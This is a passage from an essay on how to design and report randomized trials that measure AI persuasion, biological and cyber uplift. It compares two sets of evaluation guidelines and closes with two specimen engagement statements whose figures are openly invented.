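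Scoring is fairest when the same study measures both effects, as this one did. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that effects in replications of social and behavioural science studies are typically less than half as large as in the originals. If a field study finds a smaller effect than an older paid trial did, the reason might therefore be that the trial overestimated the effect rather than that engagement was low.

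Williams and colleagues have come closest to making such forecasts routine, by publishing predicted rates and checking them after release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to predict how a model's performance will improve over the next three to six months, but not how people will use the model. It asks them to say in advance which results would change their conclusions.

### What the guidelines ask for

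*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 recommendations for randomized trials. The formal criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover only tests of the AI by itself, but an appendix gives provisional advice on trials with people. The table compares their recommendations.

| | *Principles and Guidelines* | *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Log actual use and define compliance, for example as using the assigned AI for over 80% of tasks | Monitor whether people follow the study's conditions, and report notable violations |
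| Incentives | Measure effort, such as active time and number of questions to the AI | Use pay and bonuses to approach the motivation of a persistent attacker |
| Contamination of the comparison group | Track unauthorised AI use, and assign whole groups together if members might share answers | Consider blocking search engines with built-in AI, and watch for AI use after hours |
| Generalization | Define the target population and say where the results should not be applied | Say whom the participants represent and how the researchers recruited them |

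This advice would make trials easier to interpret, but even basic reporting needs improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three companies' reports on versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic left out the confidence intervals.

Neither set of guidelines addresses how many people would use the AI without being recruited. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that voluntary adoption creates "severe selection bias". That is a good reason to randomize, but a risk estimate also needs data on whether people choose to use the AI. The document tells researchers to monitor exposure and plan for participants who ignore the AI, but it treats non-use mainly as a threat to the study.

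Under the 80% example, someone who uses AI only for the two hardest of ten tasks would count as non-compliant, although a sensible person might use it exactly that way. The document's model sentence for reporting a result also includes the population, the effect and the study period, but not how many people used the AI or for how long.

This omission is less serious for biology and cyberattacks, where take-up is probably high. The advice on incentives matters more there, although no bonus a study could offer would reproduce the motivation of a group like Aum Shinrikyo. For persuasion, a trial could follow all 33 recommendations without showing how many people would choose to have the conversation.

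### Consent, access and speed

Covert persuasion is hard to study ethically because telling people about it may change the result. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for informed consent and, if a study involves deception, approval from an ethics board and an explanation to participants afterwards. Velez and colleagues found a workable compromise by warning people about persuasive information without naming the topic. The Reddit experimenters gave no such warning. Replay is easier to justify because it changes nothing that users see, but people who let a company use their conversations to improve its models may not expect the company to study their politics.

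Companies also control the best evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users let researchers publish their chats in return for free access. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, they correctly identified which would misbehave more often. Outsiders can use WildChat for a rough check on a company's claims, but a newer public collection would be much better.

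Outsiders can also send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for political changes in its answers. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. This audit needs no private data, but it can't show how many people ask those questions.

Trials can also be too slow to keep up with new models. Velez and colleagues enrolled their first participants in June 2026 and published in November, which is quick for a field experiment. But OpenAI's four releases in the replay study came about two months apart, so a five-month trial can easily be out of date when it ends. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, describe shared libraries of tasks and testing systems that record the exact version of a model, which would make trials faster to repeat. Evaluators could also replay conversations for every new model,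 refresh take-up figures every few months, and run large human trials only occasionally.

Nobody can run a field trial of a biological attack, so forecasts of how laboratory uplift translates into attacks will remain mostly unchecked. Cybercrime forecasts are easier to check because attacks are common enough for researchers to compare the forecasts with recorded losses, though many other things also affect those losses.

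### A specimen engagement statement

Reports could state the terms of engagement in a few sentences. For example, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that conversations lasted between 2.5 and 4 minutes, and that participants rated in the top half for being "engaged and on-topic" earned an extra 25 cents. From this, a reader can tell that people had a reason to seem interested. A fuller statement for a persuasion trial might read as follows, with invented figures:

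The researchers paid 2,000 British adults £2 each to discuss rent control with the model for at least three turns. Of these, 94% did, and conversations averaged six turns. Another 2,000 could discuss rent control or anything else. Six percent chose rent control, and their conversations averaged two turns. Compared with a control group, opinion moved by 9 points in the first group (95% interval 7.5 to 10.5) and by 0.3 points across everyone in the second (−1.2 to 1.8). In the company's logs, 0.8% of users discussed housing policy at least once in September. Before starting a field test, the researchers registered a prediction that the average shift across all users would be between 0.01 and 0.1 points.

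A statement for a cyber trial would need different details:

The 200 participants were students with no hacking experience, standing in for unskilled attackers working alone. The researchers assigned the targets and paid £15 an hour for up to 40 hours, plus £200 for finishing. Half the participants had access to AI with its safeguards on, and half of each group took an eight-hour course in using AI. Among those with access, median AI use was 9 hours for untrained participants and 21 hours for trained ones. Three people in the group without access used AI at home. The completion rate was 6% without access, 10% with access but no training, and 18% with both. The 18% rate is not an upper limit for skilled attackers, and the researchers did not estimate how many people would attempt an attack.
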